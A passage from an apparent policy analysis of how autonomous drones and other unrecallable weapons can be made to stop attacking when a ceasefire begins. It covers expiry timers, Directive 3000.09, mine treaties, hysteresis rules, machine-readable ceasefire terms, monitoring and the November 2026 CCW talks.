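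Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. No truce was in force at the time, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes more than eight minutes to cover 14 kilometres. If the investigators are right about the antennas, Russia's commanders could not have called the drones back even if the two governments had agreed to stop fighting during those minutes.

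People under a drone that can't be recalled have to rely on physical protection. Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The army that launched the drone can at least telephone the other side to say when and where it was launched and how long it can fly, so that they can shoot it down.

Armies have strong reasons to build drones without a radio link. An enemy can't jam such a drone or use its radio signals to locate the operator. Any limits on the drone have to be loaded before launch.

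### Limits that work without a stop order

Commanders can set four kinds of limit in advance. The first three need no radio, and the fourth takes effect when radio contact ends.

| Limit | What the weapon needs | How the limit can fail | What it would mean for South's late drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | A clock | Officers set it too long | With a ten-minute limit, the drone stops searching at 18:00 |
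| Area | Its own position | Jammed or false satellite signals | A limit at the border keeps it out of North, but in wartime South wanted it to cross |
| Number of attacks | A counter | One attack may already be too many | No effect, because the drone can attack only once |
| Return or shutdown on loss of contact | A receiver and a regular signal | An enemy can trigger it by jamming | No effect, because the drone has no radio |

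Expiry time is the hardest of these for an enemy to interfere with, since a clock needs no outside signal. It also works however the fighting stops. If every drone's permission to attack lasts ten minutes from launch, and nobody launches another after 18:00, no drone can attack after 18:10, even if the order to stop never reaches those in flight. A short limit also reduces the drone's range. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers less than 17 kilometres in ten minutes, and any time it spends searching counts towards those ten minutes.

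A drone with a receiver can make longer flights even if its permission to fire expires quickly, as long as its operators keep renewing it. Suppose South broadcasts a coded renewal every five minutes and stops at 18:00. Every drone loses its permission by 18:05, whether or not a stop order gets through. The drones don't have to transmit, although the broadcast may reveal the position of South's transmitter.

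Engineers then have to decide what the weapon does when a limit takes effect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists several options for autonomous vehicles: operating at reduced speed and capability, pausing in a safe state from which the system can recover, returning to the starting point, or shutting down permanently. These options are harder to apply to an armed drone. A drone that flies home may look like an attacker to anyone on its route, and a drone that comes down in a field leaves a live warhead there. Some of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

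In the paper's example, conventional software carries out these actions, because engineers have established methods for testing it. By the same reasoning, the clock that ends a drone's attack should be separate from the AI that recognises targets. If the AI mistakes a tractor for a tank at 18:05, the clock should still prevent the attack.

### The termination rule in Directive 3000.09

American policy already requires something close to this. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), if a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a radio cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

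Scharre (2023) points out that the 2012 version had the same rule but mentioned only time. The 2023 version adds area and allows for other limits. Scharre also notes that the wording is softer, since testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way rather than "ensure" it. Senior officials check whether a new autonomous weapon follows the rule when they review it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review, but not the underlying policy.

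Even if South had adopted the rule, it would not necessarily stop South's drone, because the drone is still within its half-hour limit at 18:10. A ceasefire changes what the officers want, but the limits they wrote stay the same. The directive's AI principles have a similar gap. They require the ability to deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior", but a drone that keeps hunting tanks after a truce is behaving as its designers intended.

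Officers could close most of this gap by planning for a possible ceasefire and setting short time limits whenever talks are under way. The Pentagon could write this into the updated directive or add it in one of the annual reviews due afterward.

### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty to make its recommended limits on an autonomous weapon's duration, area and number of strikes legally binding. It also says users should be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. If they can't, the weapon needs an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a back-up that deactivates it once it no longer serves its original military purpose. A ceasefire is a clear case of that purpose ending, but the weapon can't detect when this happens, so designers have to estimate the moment with a timer.

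Commanders can't rely on these mechanisms alone. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

### Mines as a precedent

For more than a century, governments have been writing rules for weapons that nobody can recall. Under a 1907 Hague convention on naval mines that explode on contact, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so if it misses. In modern terms, the one-hour rule is an expiry time that starts when contact is lost, and the rule on broken moorings is a limit on area.

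The convention also requires governments to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, announce danger zones once they stop watching the mines, and remove their own mines after the war. These requirements are vaguer than the technical rules, and the convention doesn't mention mines that react to a ship's magnetic field or sound. The technical rules haven't ended the danger from drifting mines either. In 2022 drifting mines appeared off Turkey and Romania, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper.

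The most precise standard is in the 1996 amended second protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It applies to anti-personnel mines that armies scatter by artillery, rocket or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, usually when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

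Together, these two figures determine how reliable the back-up has to be. If an army scatters 100,000 mines, up to 10,000 may remain after 30 days, but only 100 may still work after 120 days. The back-up can therefore fail in at most 100 of the 10,000 remaining mines, or 1%:

0.10 × *f* ≤ 0.001, which means *f* ≤ 0.01

If self-destruction fails in 2% of mines, the back-up may fail in 5% of those. Here *f* is the failure rate among mines that have already failed once, which could be higher than the rate among new mines if the same damage affects both mechanisms. This makes a battery a good back-up, because a mine whose battery dies early may fail to destroy itself but can't detonate normally either.

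Evidence from the field suggests that tests can underestimate how often self-destruct mechanisms fail. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and military testing had indicated that almost none would fail. But US congressional auditors reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found about 1,700 that had not destroyed themselves. That would be about 1.4% of all the mines used, which is well below the later limit of 10% but far higher than the rate in testing. The true rate may have been higher, because other teams cleared the rest of Kuwait, or lower, if some of the 1,700 had never become active. The figure also doesn't show how many of the mines could still explode, so it can't be used to judge how well the back-up worked.

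The method of using two separate mechanisms, each with a failure rate that engineers can measure, would transfer well to drones, but the time limits would have to be much shorter. A mine scattered the day before a ceasefire may lawfully stay active for another four weeks, whereas a drone has to stop within minutes. The failure rate would also have to be lower. If one drone in ten failed to shut down, two of South's 20 could go on attacking after the truce. A back-up that failed 1% of the time would reduce that number to an average of 0.02 drones.

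The history of mines also gives a reason not to rely on timers. In 1997 most governments agreed to ban all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves, because a mine with a timer still can't distinguish a soldier from a child while it is active. For similar reasons, the ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting those that attack objects such as missiles and warships.

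### Oktenli's rule: withdraw at once, restore slowly

Most of these limits withdraw permission to fire but include little about how to restore it. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that withdrawing and restoring permission should follow different rules, which he summarises as "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

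His example is a loitering munition that loses its data link while its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link returns for a moment, or one good position reading arrives. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission immediately, even though most of the evidence is still poor. An enemy who understands this can choose when the weapon may fire by briefly switching off a jammer.

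Oktenli proposes a process with four parts:

- **Evidence for each action.** Before the weapon enters service, engineers list what has to be true for it to navigate, track, recommend an attack or carry one out. Lawyers and commanders review the list.
- **Separate rules for loss and recovery.** If a mandatory condition fails, the permission ends at once. It returns only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it or an operator has given new input, or after some combination of these.
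- **Permission tied to its evidence.** If the target track, the navigation data, the software version or the orders change before the weapon fires, the old permission lapses.
- **Attacks on the recovery rule.** Testers try to make the weapon regain permission too early.

He does not propose the same waiting time for all weapons. A short-range defence under mass attack may need permission to fire restored within seconds, whereas a loitering munition near civilians can wait much longer.

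Oktenli writes about electronic warfare, but the third part is especially useful for a truce. Suppose an officer in North approves a strike on a fuel depot at 17:58, the orders change at 18:00, and the guns are not ready until 18:01. The change in orders voids the approval, so nobody has to remember to cancel it.

No one has yet reported a test of the proposal. It is plausible because it combines familiar engineering methods and because the directive already calls for most of its parts. The directive requires engineers to test each new "operating state" of a weapon, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. A ceasefire mode would presumably count as a new state.

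### Hysteresis and rapid switching

If evidence hovers around a single threshold, a weapon can gain and lose permission to fire again and again. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so that it doesn't switch every few seconds.

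In the illustration below, software scores the quality of its evidence from 0 to 1 every ten seconds. One rule allows firing whenever the score is at least 0.8. The other withdraws permission when the score falls below 0.8 and restores it only after three consecutive scores above 0.9.

| Seconds | Score | One threshold | With hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | May fire | May fire |
| 10 | 0.78 | May not fire | May not fire |
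| 20 | 0.82 | May fire | May not fire |
| 30 | 0.79 | May not fire | May not fire |
| 40 | 0.83 | May fire | May not fire |
| 50 | 0.91 | May fire | May not fire |
| 60 | 0.92 | May fire | May not fire |
| 70 | 0.93 | May fire | May fire |

Both rules withdraw permission at ten seconds, but the single threshold restores it twice within the next half-minute on evidence that has barely improved.

Requiring several good readings in a row also protects against chance errors. Suppose a jammed sensor takes a reading every second, and 10% of its readings are misleadingly good. Over a minute, the chance of at least one such reading is 99.8%, but the chance of five in a row is about one in 2,000. This assumes that the errors are random. An enemy who controls the jammer can turn it off for five seconds, and will do so if that is enough to restore permission to fire. Confirmation from a different kind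 of sensor, or from an officer, is harder for an enemy to bring about.

Control theory offers a more general reason to avoid rapid switching. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which is about software agents in ordinary organisations, cites a 1999 result by the engineers João Hespanha and Stephen Morse. A system that switches quickly between several modes can become unstable even if each mode is stable by itself. It remains stable if it stays long enough in each mode on average, a period known as the average dwell time. In the usual form of the condition, the number of switches in a period of length *T* is at most

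*N*₀ + *T* ÷ *τ*

where *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀ allows for a few quick switches. With *τ* at ten minutes and *N*₀ at two, a system could switch at most eight times in an hour.

This condition treats all switches alike, so a battery that had used up its allowance might have to stay in a mode that lets it fire. North's engineers should instead apply the minimum stay only to the return of permission, and make withdrawal always immediate. Permission will switch on and off repeatedly if the stay is too short, but a stay that is too long may leave the battery locked when North needs it.

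### Permission states on the border

North could use three permission states, based on the order its lawyers drafted.

| State | What starts it | Air defences | Counter-fire battery | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | An order from the government | Destroy incoming weapons | Fires under wartime rules | Attack within a set time and area |
| Ceasefire | The clock reaching 18:00, or an earlier stop order | Destroy armed drones, shells and missiles inside North's airspace, if the wreckage is unlikely to hurt anyone | Tracks launches, and fires only with an officer's approval | Stay on the ground, and any in the air return or shut down |
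| Suspected violation | An impact, or an armed drone crossing the border | As in a ceasefire, with extra crews on duty | Calculates where the attack came from, and still fires only with an officer's approval | Stay on the ground |

The last two states allow the same automatic firing. A suspected violation only puts crews on alert and brings an officer to the telephone. A militia that fired one mortar shell every hour could therefore push North in and out of the suspected-violation state all night without triggering any automatic fire across the border.

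Some changes of state are deliberately harder to make than others. Any credible sign of an attack immediately triggers the suspected violation state. North returns to the ordinary ceasefire state after 30 minutes without another incident, once an officer has reviewed the evidence. Only the government can return the weapons to the war state, through an order that two officers confirm with separate keys.

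At 18:10 South's late drone crosses the border, North's air defences destroy it, and North enters the suspected-violation state. An officer telephones South and learns that South launched one drone, at 17:50, and that it had no radio. If nothing else happens, North returns to the ceasefire state at 18:40.

Suppose instead that the drone gets through and hits the fuel truck at 18:14. Two minutes later, North's radar and a camera both show a crew in South preparing another launch, and an officer approves two shells. The crew packs up and drives away before the guns fire. The approval depended on that crew being at that position, so it lapses. To fire somewhere else, the officer has to look at the new evidence and decide again.

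### Jamming as a sanctuary

If poor evidence or a lost link takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can protect itself by jamming everything nearby. Oktenli anticipates this objection and replies that an enemy will jam in any case, and that leaving a weapon with full permission doesn't defeat the jamming but lets the weapon attack with less information about what it is attacking.

He also recommends deciding before the mission which functions a weapon keeps in poor conditions. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, watch, follow a target, relay data or return to a safe area. Or it could keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several of its own sensors identify the target. For example, a radar-hunting drone with a working camera might still attack a radar vehicle that it both sees and detects by radio.

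This reply makes the sanctuary smaller but doesn't remove it. A drone that can only watch a column of tanks will not stop the column, and some commanders would rather accept more mistakes than lose a battle. The directive allows for this view. It lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, but also says that reducing the danger of failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

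In open war, armies will probably refuse to shut down every drone that loses contact, because on a front as heavily jammed as Ukraine's, such a rule would disable many of them. Expiry times and area limits are more realistic there, especially expiry times, because a drone's clock keeps running under jamming.

During a ceasefire, the objection is much weaker. If South jams North's drones after 18:00 and they stay on the ground, North loses very little, because the drones should not be attacking anyone. North would worry more that the jamming was cover for an attack. Its officers could treat heavy jamming as a suspected violation and put their crews on alert while keeping the guns locked.

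### When a force that has stood down is attacked

An army that withdraws permission quickly and restores it slowly may be caught unprepared. South Vietnam declared a truce for the Tet holiday of January 1968 and let many of its soldiers go home. Communist forces, which had announced their own truce, attacked several cities in the early hours of 30 January. The government cancelled its truce that morning and recalled its troops, but many had not returned when the main wave of attacks began the following night.

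South Vietnam had difficulty because its soldiers were far from their posts. North can avoid this by withdrawing permission without reducing readiness. Its crews can stay beside loaded guns, its radars can stay on, and its air defences can keep their automatic permission to intercept. Restoring the battery's permission then takes only as long as one officer needs to decide.

Even that may lead to losses. If the officer needs three minutes and South fires ten shells every 30 seconds, about 60 shells arrive before North can return fire. North's generals could reasonably decide to let an officer at the battery, rather than one at a distant headquarters, approve a limited response.

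Losing contact with headquarters should never give a weapon more permission than it had before. If the battery regained its automatic permission whenever headquarters stopped answering, on the assumption that an attack had destroyed headquarters, a jammer, a cut cable or a power failure could start the shelling. North can prepare for the loss of a headquarters by naming deputies in advance and giving them keys of their own.

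## Ceasefire terms and agreements that machines can follow

North's weapons enter their ceasefire state at 18:00, and several of their limits depend on the exact position of the border. South's weapons need to use the same time and border, so both armies should take these from the ceasefire agreement. But diplomats write agreements for people, who can infer details that the text omits.

### Why software cannot follow "cease all hostilities"

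An officer who reads "cease all hostilities" can order the guns to stop and ask a superior about the doubtful cases, but an engineer has to settle those cases in advance. The phrase contains no time, area or definition of hostilities. Shelling a trench clearly counts, but people could disagree about flying a camera over it, jamming a radio or using a drone to carry food to one's own troops.

Diplomats sometimes choose vague words so that each government can sign the text and keep its own reading of it. In *Enabling Peace*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) paper on monitoring a possible ceasefire in Ukraine, Kemp (2026) accepts that vagueness can help the parties reach a political agreement. But Kemp argues that "ambiguity kills" in the ceasefire itself, so its technical terms should be precise.

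*Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026) identifies the challenges that drones pose to ceasefires and offers practical options for mediators, negotiators and monitors. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published the study on 23 November 2026.

### Disputed drones in recent ceasefires

Three ceasefires since the start of 2025 show how vague terms can lead to disputes about drones. There is no public evidence that the drones in these disputes chose their own targets.

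On 18 March 2025, after President Trump and President Putin spoke by phone, the White House announced a ceasefire covering "energy and infrastructure" in the war in Ukraine. The Kremlin said it covered energy infrastructure, a much shorter list of targets. Two nights later, Russian drones hit Odesa, and The Diplomat's *The Drone Dilemma* (2025) describes fires in warehouses and residential blocks. A warehouse might count as infrastructure, but it is not an energy facility, so the attack could have broken the American version of the terms but not the Russian one.

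A week after the call, the Kremlin published a list of protected facilities, including refineries, power stations and dams. The Kremlin said the 30-day halt had begun on 18 March, but a weapon cannot comply with a start time that has already passed. Each side accused the other of violations, and in April the Kremlin said the halt had expired.

India and Pakistan set a clearer start time for their ceasefire. On 10 May 2025, senior officers of the two armies agreed by telephone to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 17:00 Indian time. Within hours, people in Indian-administered Kashmir reported drones and explosions. India accused Pakistan of repeated violations, and Pakistan denied this and accused India of the same. The officers spoke again on 12 May, and the ceasefire held.

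The terms did not settle whether an unarmed surveillance flight was "military action". There was also no monitor that both governments trusted to establish whose the drones were, since India does not accept a role for the small UN observer mission in Kashmir. The telephone line probably helped this ceasefire more than its wording did, because the officers who had arranged it could keep talking to each other.

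Thailand and Cambodia stopped fighting at noon on 27 December 2025. Their agreement froze troop positions and banned each side from flying into the other's airspace for military purposes. The Thai army then said more than 250 drones had flown in from Cambodia on the night of 28 December, and called this a violation. Cambodia's foreign minister described it as a small issue involving drones that both sides had seen near the border, and said the two countries would investigate. Thailand briefly delayed the planned release of 18 Cambodian prisoners but freed them on 31 December.

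A week later, an explosion injured a Thai soldier. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026) reports that Cambodia attributed it to the negligent firing of a weapon. An earlier accord had been more fragile, and Thailand suspended its obligations under it in November 2025, on the same day that it blamed Cambodia for a mine explosion. An automatic rule that treated every explosion as a violation would have acted at least as fast as the Thai government did in November, and it would have left Cambodia less chance to explain the January explosion.

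### Time, area and height

The start time should be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard from which countries calculate local time. If a ceasefire starts at 17:00 in Delhi, it is 16:30 in Islamabad. Officers can easily allow for this, but a drone with 17:00 entered on a clock set to Pakistani time would keep searching for targets for an extra half hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, it could cover another 50 kilometres. The clocks are accurate enough, since even a cheap one that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than two seconds a day.

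An agreement also needs a last launch time for weapons that nobody can recall. The gap between that time and the start of the ceasefire should be at least as long as the weapon can fly. If the ceasefire starts at 18:00, the last launch is at 17:30 for South's drones, which can fly for 30 minutes, and at 09:00 for a loitering munition that can fly for nine hours.

The agreement has to define the area as a list of coordinates in a mapping system that both armies use. Agreeing on the area is often the hardest part of the negotiation. PILPG, a group of lawyers who advise on peace talks, warns in its *Ukraine Drafting Notes* of disputes over the exact boundaries of withdrawal zones. Bosack adds that a line following the old front is unlikely to have fences or markers, so the two armies may disagree about where it runs until someone surveys it.

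A buffer zone makes small disagreements about the border's location less dangerous. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs two minutes to detect that its navigation has failed and turn round. It covers 3.3 kilometres in that time. If the two sides' maps differ by 500 metres and the drone's own position may be wrong by 200 metres, the drone has to stay about four kilometres from the border to avoid crossing it by accident.

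According to Bosack, the 2018 military agreement between North and South Korea banned drones within 10 kilometres of the land boundary in the west and within 15 kilometres in the east. An engineer could load these figures directly into a drone's navigation software. Both sides have since abandoned the agreement, despite its precise limits.

Kemp suggests keeping drones out of the buffer zone in Ukraine, or at least banning them below an agreed altitude such as 3,000 metres. The agreement would have to specify whether altitude is measured from sea level or from the ground, because a drone flying 3,000 metres above sea level is only 2,200 metres above the top of an 800-metre hill.

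### Which drones to ban and how to recognise the rest

A ceasefire that bans "military drones" would leave room for dispute about which drones it covers. UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) explains that the line between the best civilian drones and the simpler military ones is increasingly blurred. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes one-way attack drones that are becoming more like short-range missiles. If the ban doesn't mention missiles, the parties could therefore disagree about whether it covers the fastest drones.

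Negotiators can avoid much of this by listing what is allowed. Bosack calls this a "positive list", which forbids anything not on it, as distinct from a "negative list", which allows anything it doesn't forbid. The Korean armistice of 1953 has no provisions on drones. It would let either army fly any drone in the demilitarised zone between the two countries if read as a negative list, and would forbid every drone flight there if read as a positive one. A positive list suits software better, because an engineer can check a drone against a short register but can't list every model that someone might build.

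The permitted drones then need a way to identify themselves. Kemp describes a proposal for each authorised drone to transmit a digital signature that changes rapidly and that both sides can check against a shared register. A drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm. The register would use a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The blockchain would not stop an enemy from copying a drone's signal, but the copy would soon be out of date because the signature keeps changing.

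Such an alarm should alert an officer but not allow a weapon to fire, because a missing signature proves as little as a missing reply to an identification friend or foe query.

Kemp also suggests reserving a few radio channels for monitors' drones and placing receivers along the edge of the zone to detect unauthorised transmissions. If the agreement allowed it, monitors could jam an intruding drone's channel and leave their own clear. Receivers and jamming are of little use against drones on fibre-optic cables, so Kemp recommends radar, cameras and nets as well.

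### The border ceasefire as a set of values

Suppose North and South both use local time two hours ahead of UTC. Their officers could attach the following schedule to the political text.

| Subject | Value | Effect on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Last launch of weapons without a radio | 15:30:00 UTC (17:30 local time) | Crews lock the launchers |
| Start | 16:00:00 UTC (18:00 local time) | All weapons enter the ceasefire state |
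| Border | A numbered list of points in the coordinate system that GPS uses | No weapon may cross or fire across the line without an officer's approval |
| Closed strip | 10 kilometres on each side, up to 3,000 metres above sea level | Both armies keep their drones out |
| Permitted drones | Monitors' and rescue drones on a shared register | Air defences may not fire at a drone that is sending a valid signature |
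| Weapons that nobody can recall | Launch time, search area and latest possible landing time for each | Either side may destroy them anywhere in the strip |
| Contact | A telephone line with an officer on duty at each end | None; people investigate incidents |
| End | A signed order from either government, after the agreed notice | No clock can restore the war state |

The last row matters most in a temporary truce. If every weapon returned to its wartime rules when a three-day ceasefire ended, the war would resume automatically, even if diplomats were ten minutes from extending the truce. Permission to attack should expire automatically, but the end of a ceasefire should not restore it.

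If both armies receive the schedule by 17:30, South never launches its drone at 17:50. If the news reaches South's officers only at 17:55, they can telephone North and add the drone to the list. The entry records one drone, launched at 15:50 UTC (17:50 local time), with power until 16:20 UTC (18:20 local time). North's radar detects the drone at 18:07, five kilometres short of the border. Because the drone is on the list and inside the strip, North may shoot it down at once, three minutes before it would have crossed. South's officers expect the interceptor, so they are less likely to mistake it for an attack.

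A dishonest government could list 20 drones as "late" in its notice and use them for a last attack, so the notice should not protect the drones or excuse any damage they do. A limit on the number of listed weapons would also help, because only a few drones could plausibly be late.

The two armies also need to check that they have the same file. An error of 0.01 degrees in a latitude moves a point on the border by about a kilometre. Each army can run its file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and read the string to the other over the telephone. If the files differ by even one digit, the strings will almost certainly differ too. Neither army has to reveal its software, but matching strings don't prove that either army has installed the file in its weapons.

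The schedule does not cover cyberattacks. Kemp thinks a ceasefire agreement should probably leave out detailed limits on them, because attacks are hard to attribute and a single one by a rogue group could make the deal collapse. The agreement could still define a cyberattack and commit both sides to stop launching them. For North and South, the closest equivalent to the list of late drones would be a list of the malicious programs each side still has running in the other's networks. That list would be much harder to obtain, because disclosing a program would usually reveal how it got in.

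### How monitors can tell a violation from a malfunction

If South's drone reached North without notice, someone would have to find out why. Writers on ceasefires separate monitoring (observing what happens) from verification (investigating whether it broke the agreement). *Ceasefire monitoring and verification* summarises an argument by the researchers Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher that monitoring can show whether a violation was accidental or intentional, and so reduce the risk that an accident restarts the fighting.

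Grand-Clément's 2022 UNIDIR study, *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, identified 18 technologies that could help monitor and verify ceasefires remotely. Fifteen of them collect data: cameras, radars, satellites, drones, other aerial platforms, advanced binoculars, acoustic, infrasound, seismic and motion sensors, biometrics, radio tags, cyber monitoring, crowdsourcing and the automatic collection of online material. The other three are AI and data fusion, which help to analyse the results, and communications technology. Some are already in use. ZIF's *100 Voices on Technology & Peace Operations* mentions cameras with motion sensors along the buffer zone in Cyprus, and radars and drones in Mali.

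Grand-Clément found that the technologies used in ceasefires so far have mainly collected data, and that verification seems less suited to technology. A radar can record that a drone crossed a line at 18:10, but the cause may have been a broken aerial, an order or a typing error. Investigators could combine several kinds of evidence to find out which.

| Evidence | More typical of a malfunction | More typical of a deliberate violation |
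|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Straight on, in line with the last command | Turns towards a target or around defences |
| Radio signals | Contact stops before the drone crosses | An operator is still sending commands |
| Number of drones | One | Several, arriving together |
| Owner's response | A prompt warning with the launch data | Denial, or more launches |
| Wreckage | A failed part, or an old start time in memory | Coordinates entered after the ceasefire began |

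The first row follows from what Bosack calls a lost link, in which a drone loses contact with its operator and continues on its last known commands. Similarly, a "runaway gun" keeps firing after the operator releases the trigger, until it runs out of ammunition or someone cuts off the supply. By contrast, the known problem so far with South Korea's remotely controlled guns in the demilitarised zone is that one failed to shoot when soldiers tried to return fire in May 2020.

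No row in the table is decisive, because an attacker could imitate a fault by sending one drone in a straight line with its radio off. The table is also a poor fit for South's drone, which was working properly and had no radio. Its flight path and silence would be the same whether South's officers had launched it before the ceasefire or in defiance of it. The launch time would show which happened, and South's own log is the best record of that time.

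If one drone flight in 100 strayed across a border by accident, 250 strays in one night would require about 25,000 flights, so the Thai army's figure is hard to explain by malfunctions alone. The drones could have been part of an organised operation, but the count might also include civilian drones, repeated sightings of the same drone or lights in the sky. Radar recordings from both sides would help to distinguish between these explanations.

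Recordings are useful only if their clocks agree. In the border example, South's drone crosses at 18:10 and North's shells land at 18:12. If the clock on South's radar is three minutes slow, South's record shows the shells landing at 18:09, apparently before the drone crossed. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so a one-second error in a sensor's clock can also shift the estimated distance to a gun by that much. Kemp recommends recording radio events on the same clock as video and radar, and combining several kinds of sound and ground sensors to help work out who fired.

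People still have to inspect the sites of reported violations in person. Kemp mentions the "three-in-a-jeep" model, in which representatives of both sides visit the site with a neutral monitor. The parties would also have to agree which incidents to investigate, since reporting every burst of rifle fire would be unmanageable. Publishing a list of violations without saying who committed them is also risky, because each government can quote the entries that suit it.

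An AI camera may misinterpret what it records. Bosack notes that North Korean soldiers sometimes do manual work in the demilitarised zone, and that axes and other tools can look like small arms, particularly in thermal images. Defectors also cross the zone. South Korea plans for surveillance there to eventually run autonomously, with people stepping in only after an incident. Bosack accepts this for fixed surveillance equipment, but wants a person in the decision loop for any system that can use force.

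### When monitoring causes trouble

During the international monitoring mission in Ukraine that ended in 2022, fighters shot at the monitors' cameras and interfered with their drones. Kemp reports that armed forces often expect fewer consequences for such attacks than for obstructing human monitors, and may use them to test how the monitors react. A conspicuous colour, flashing lights or a transponder would make a monitor's drone easier to recognise, and the ceasefire agreement should treat an attack on it as a violation.

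Drones can also raise tension by their presence alone. North Korean drones entered South Korean airspace in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and after the 2022 incursion South Korea sent its own drones north. In January 2026, North Korea accused the South of at least two more flights. Bosack warns that one side's new surveillance systems can prompt the other to introduce more of its own, leaving both less secure. He therefore recommends writing the use of drones and AI into an agreement before anyone deploys them.

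Grand-Clément cites an estimate that about 70% of ceasefires have no monitoring and verification arrangements, and research showing that monitored ceasefires last longer. That may be partly because governments that intend to keep a ceasefire have less reason to object to monitors.

### Agreements made before a crisis

Rules for radio channels and drone signatures are better settled in advance, because a ceasefire negotiated in a few hours leaves little time for them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea in advance, in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Their warships were to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. Each navy was normally to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. Officers also met regularly to discuss incidents without the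 publicity of diplomatic protests.

The agreement gave both navies a common standard for dangerous conduct and a regular forum for complaints, but it did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships that were sailing through Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

That standard has a gap, because the 1972 text defines an aircraft as a *manned* military craft. On 14 March 2023, according to the United States, a Russian Su-27 fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. The United States later released video of the encounter. The 1972 definition leaves out the MQ-9, which people were flying remotely, and it would leave out an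 autonomous aircraft too.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggest other confidence-building measures, such as marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them. Officers who saw the mark on an approaching drone would know that it might have no human operator, so they could treat its failure to answer warnings as weaker evidence of hostile intent. But armies have reasons to hide which of their drones are autonomous, and a false mark could help an attacker. Closed areas are easier to check, because radar can detect a drone inside one and nobody needs to know what software it runs.

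A hotline works with any kind of weapon. The call between the Indian and Pakistani officers on 10 May 2025 set the terms of a ceasefire less than two hours before it began. Hotlines fail when one side stops answering, as North Korea did with South Korea's routine calls in April 2023. The officer who answers also needs useful information. On the border, South's duty officer can explain the late drone only with access to the launch log.

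### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the protocol on self-destructing mines. In August 2026, the heads of the UN and the ICRC urged governments to use the treaty's review conference in November to begin negotiating binding rules, according to UNN's *UN and ICRC called for restrictions on autonomous weapons*.

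The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate for a binding treaty. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions need the consent of all 128 member states. They agreed to continue talks on new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant step but acknowledged it fell short of the secretary-general's expectations.

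Neither account mentions a rule on ending attacks when a ceasefire begins. The convention's expert group came closest in 2023, when it agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. Such limits would stop some weapons in time, like the expiry times commanders can already set. Even a binding treaty could not supply the start time or coordinates of a particular ceasefire, so North and South would still have to agree on those, which they can do without waiting for 128 states to agree.

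### Secrecy, weak verification and groups outside the agreement

North will not show South the code that controls when its air defences fire, because South could use it to find a way past them. The schedule of values partly avoids this problem because it describes what weapons may do without explaining how their software works. But an army may still refuse to announce its unrecallable weapons if doing so would reveal that it has them. PILPG's *Key Concepts Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring* notes that warring parties tend to prefer narrow agreements and limited monitoring.

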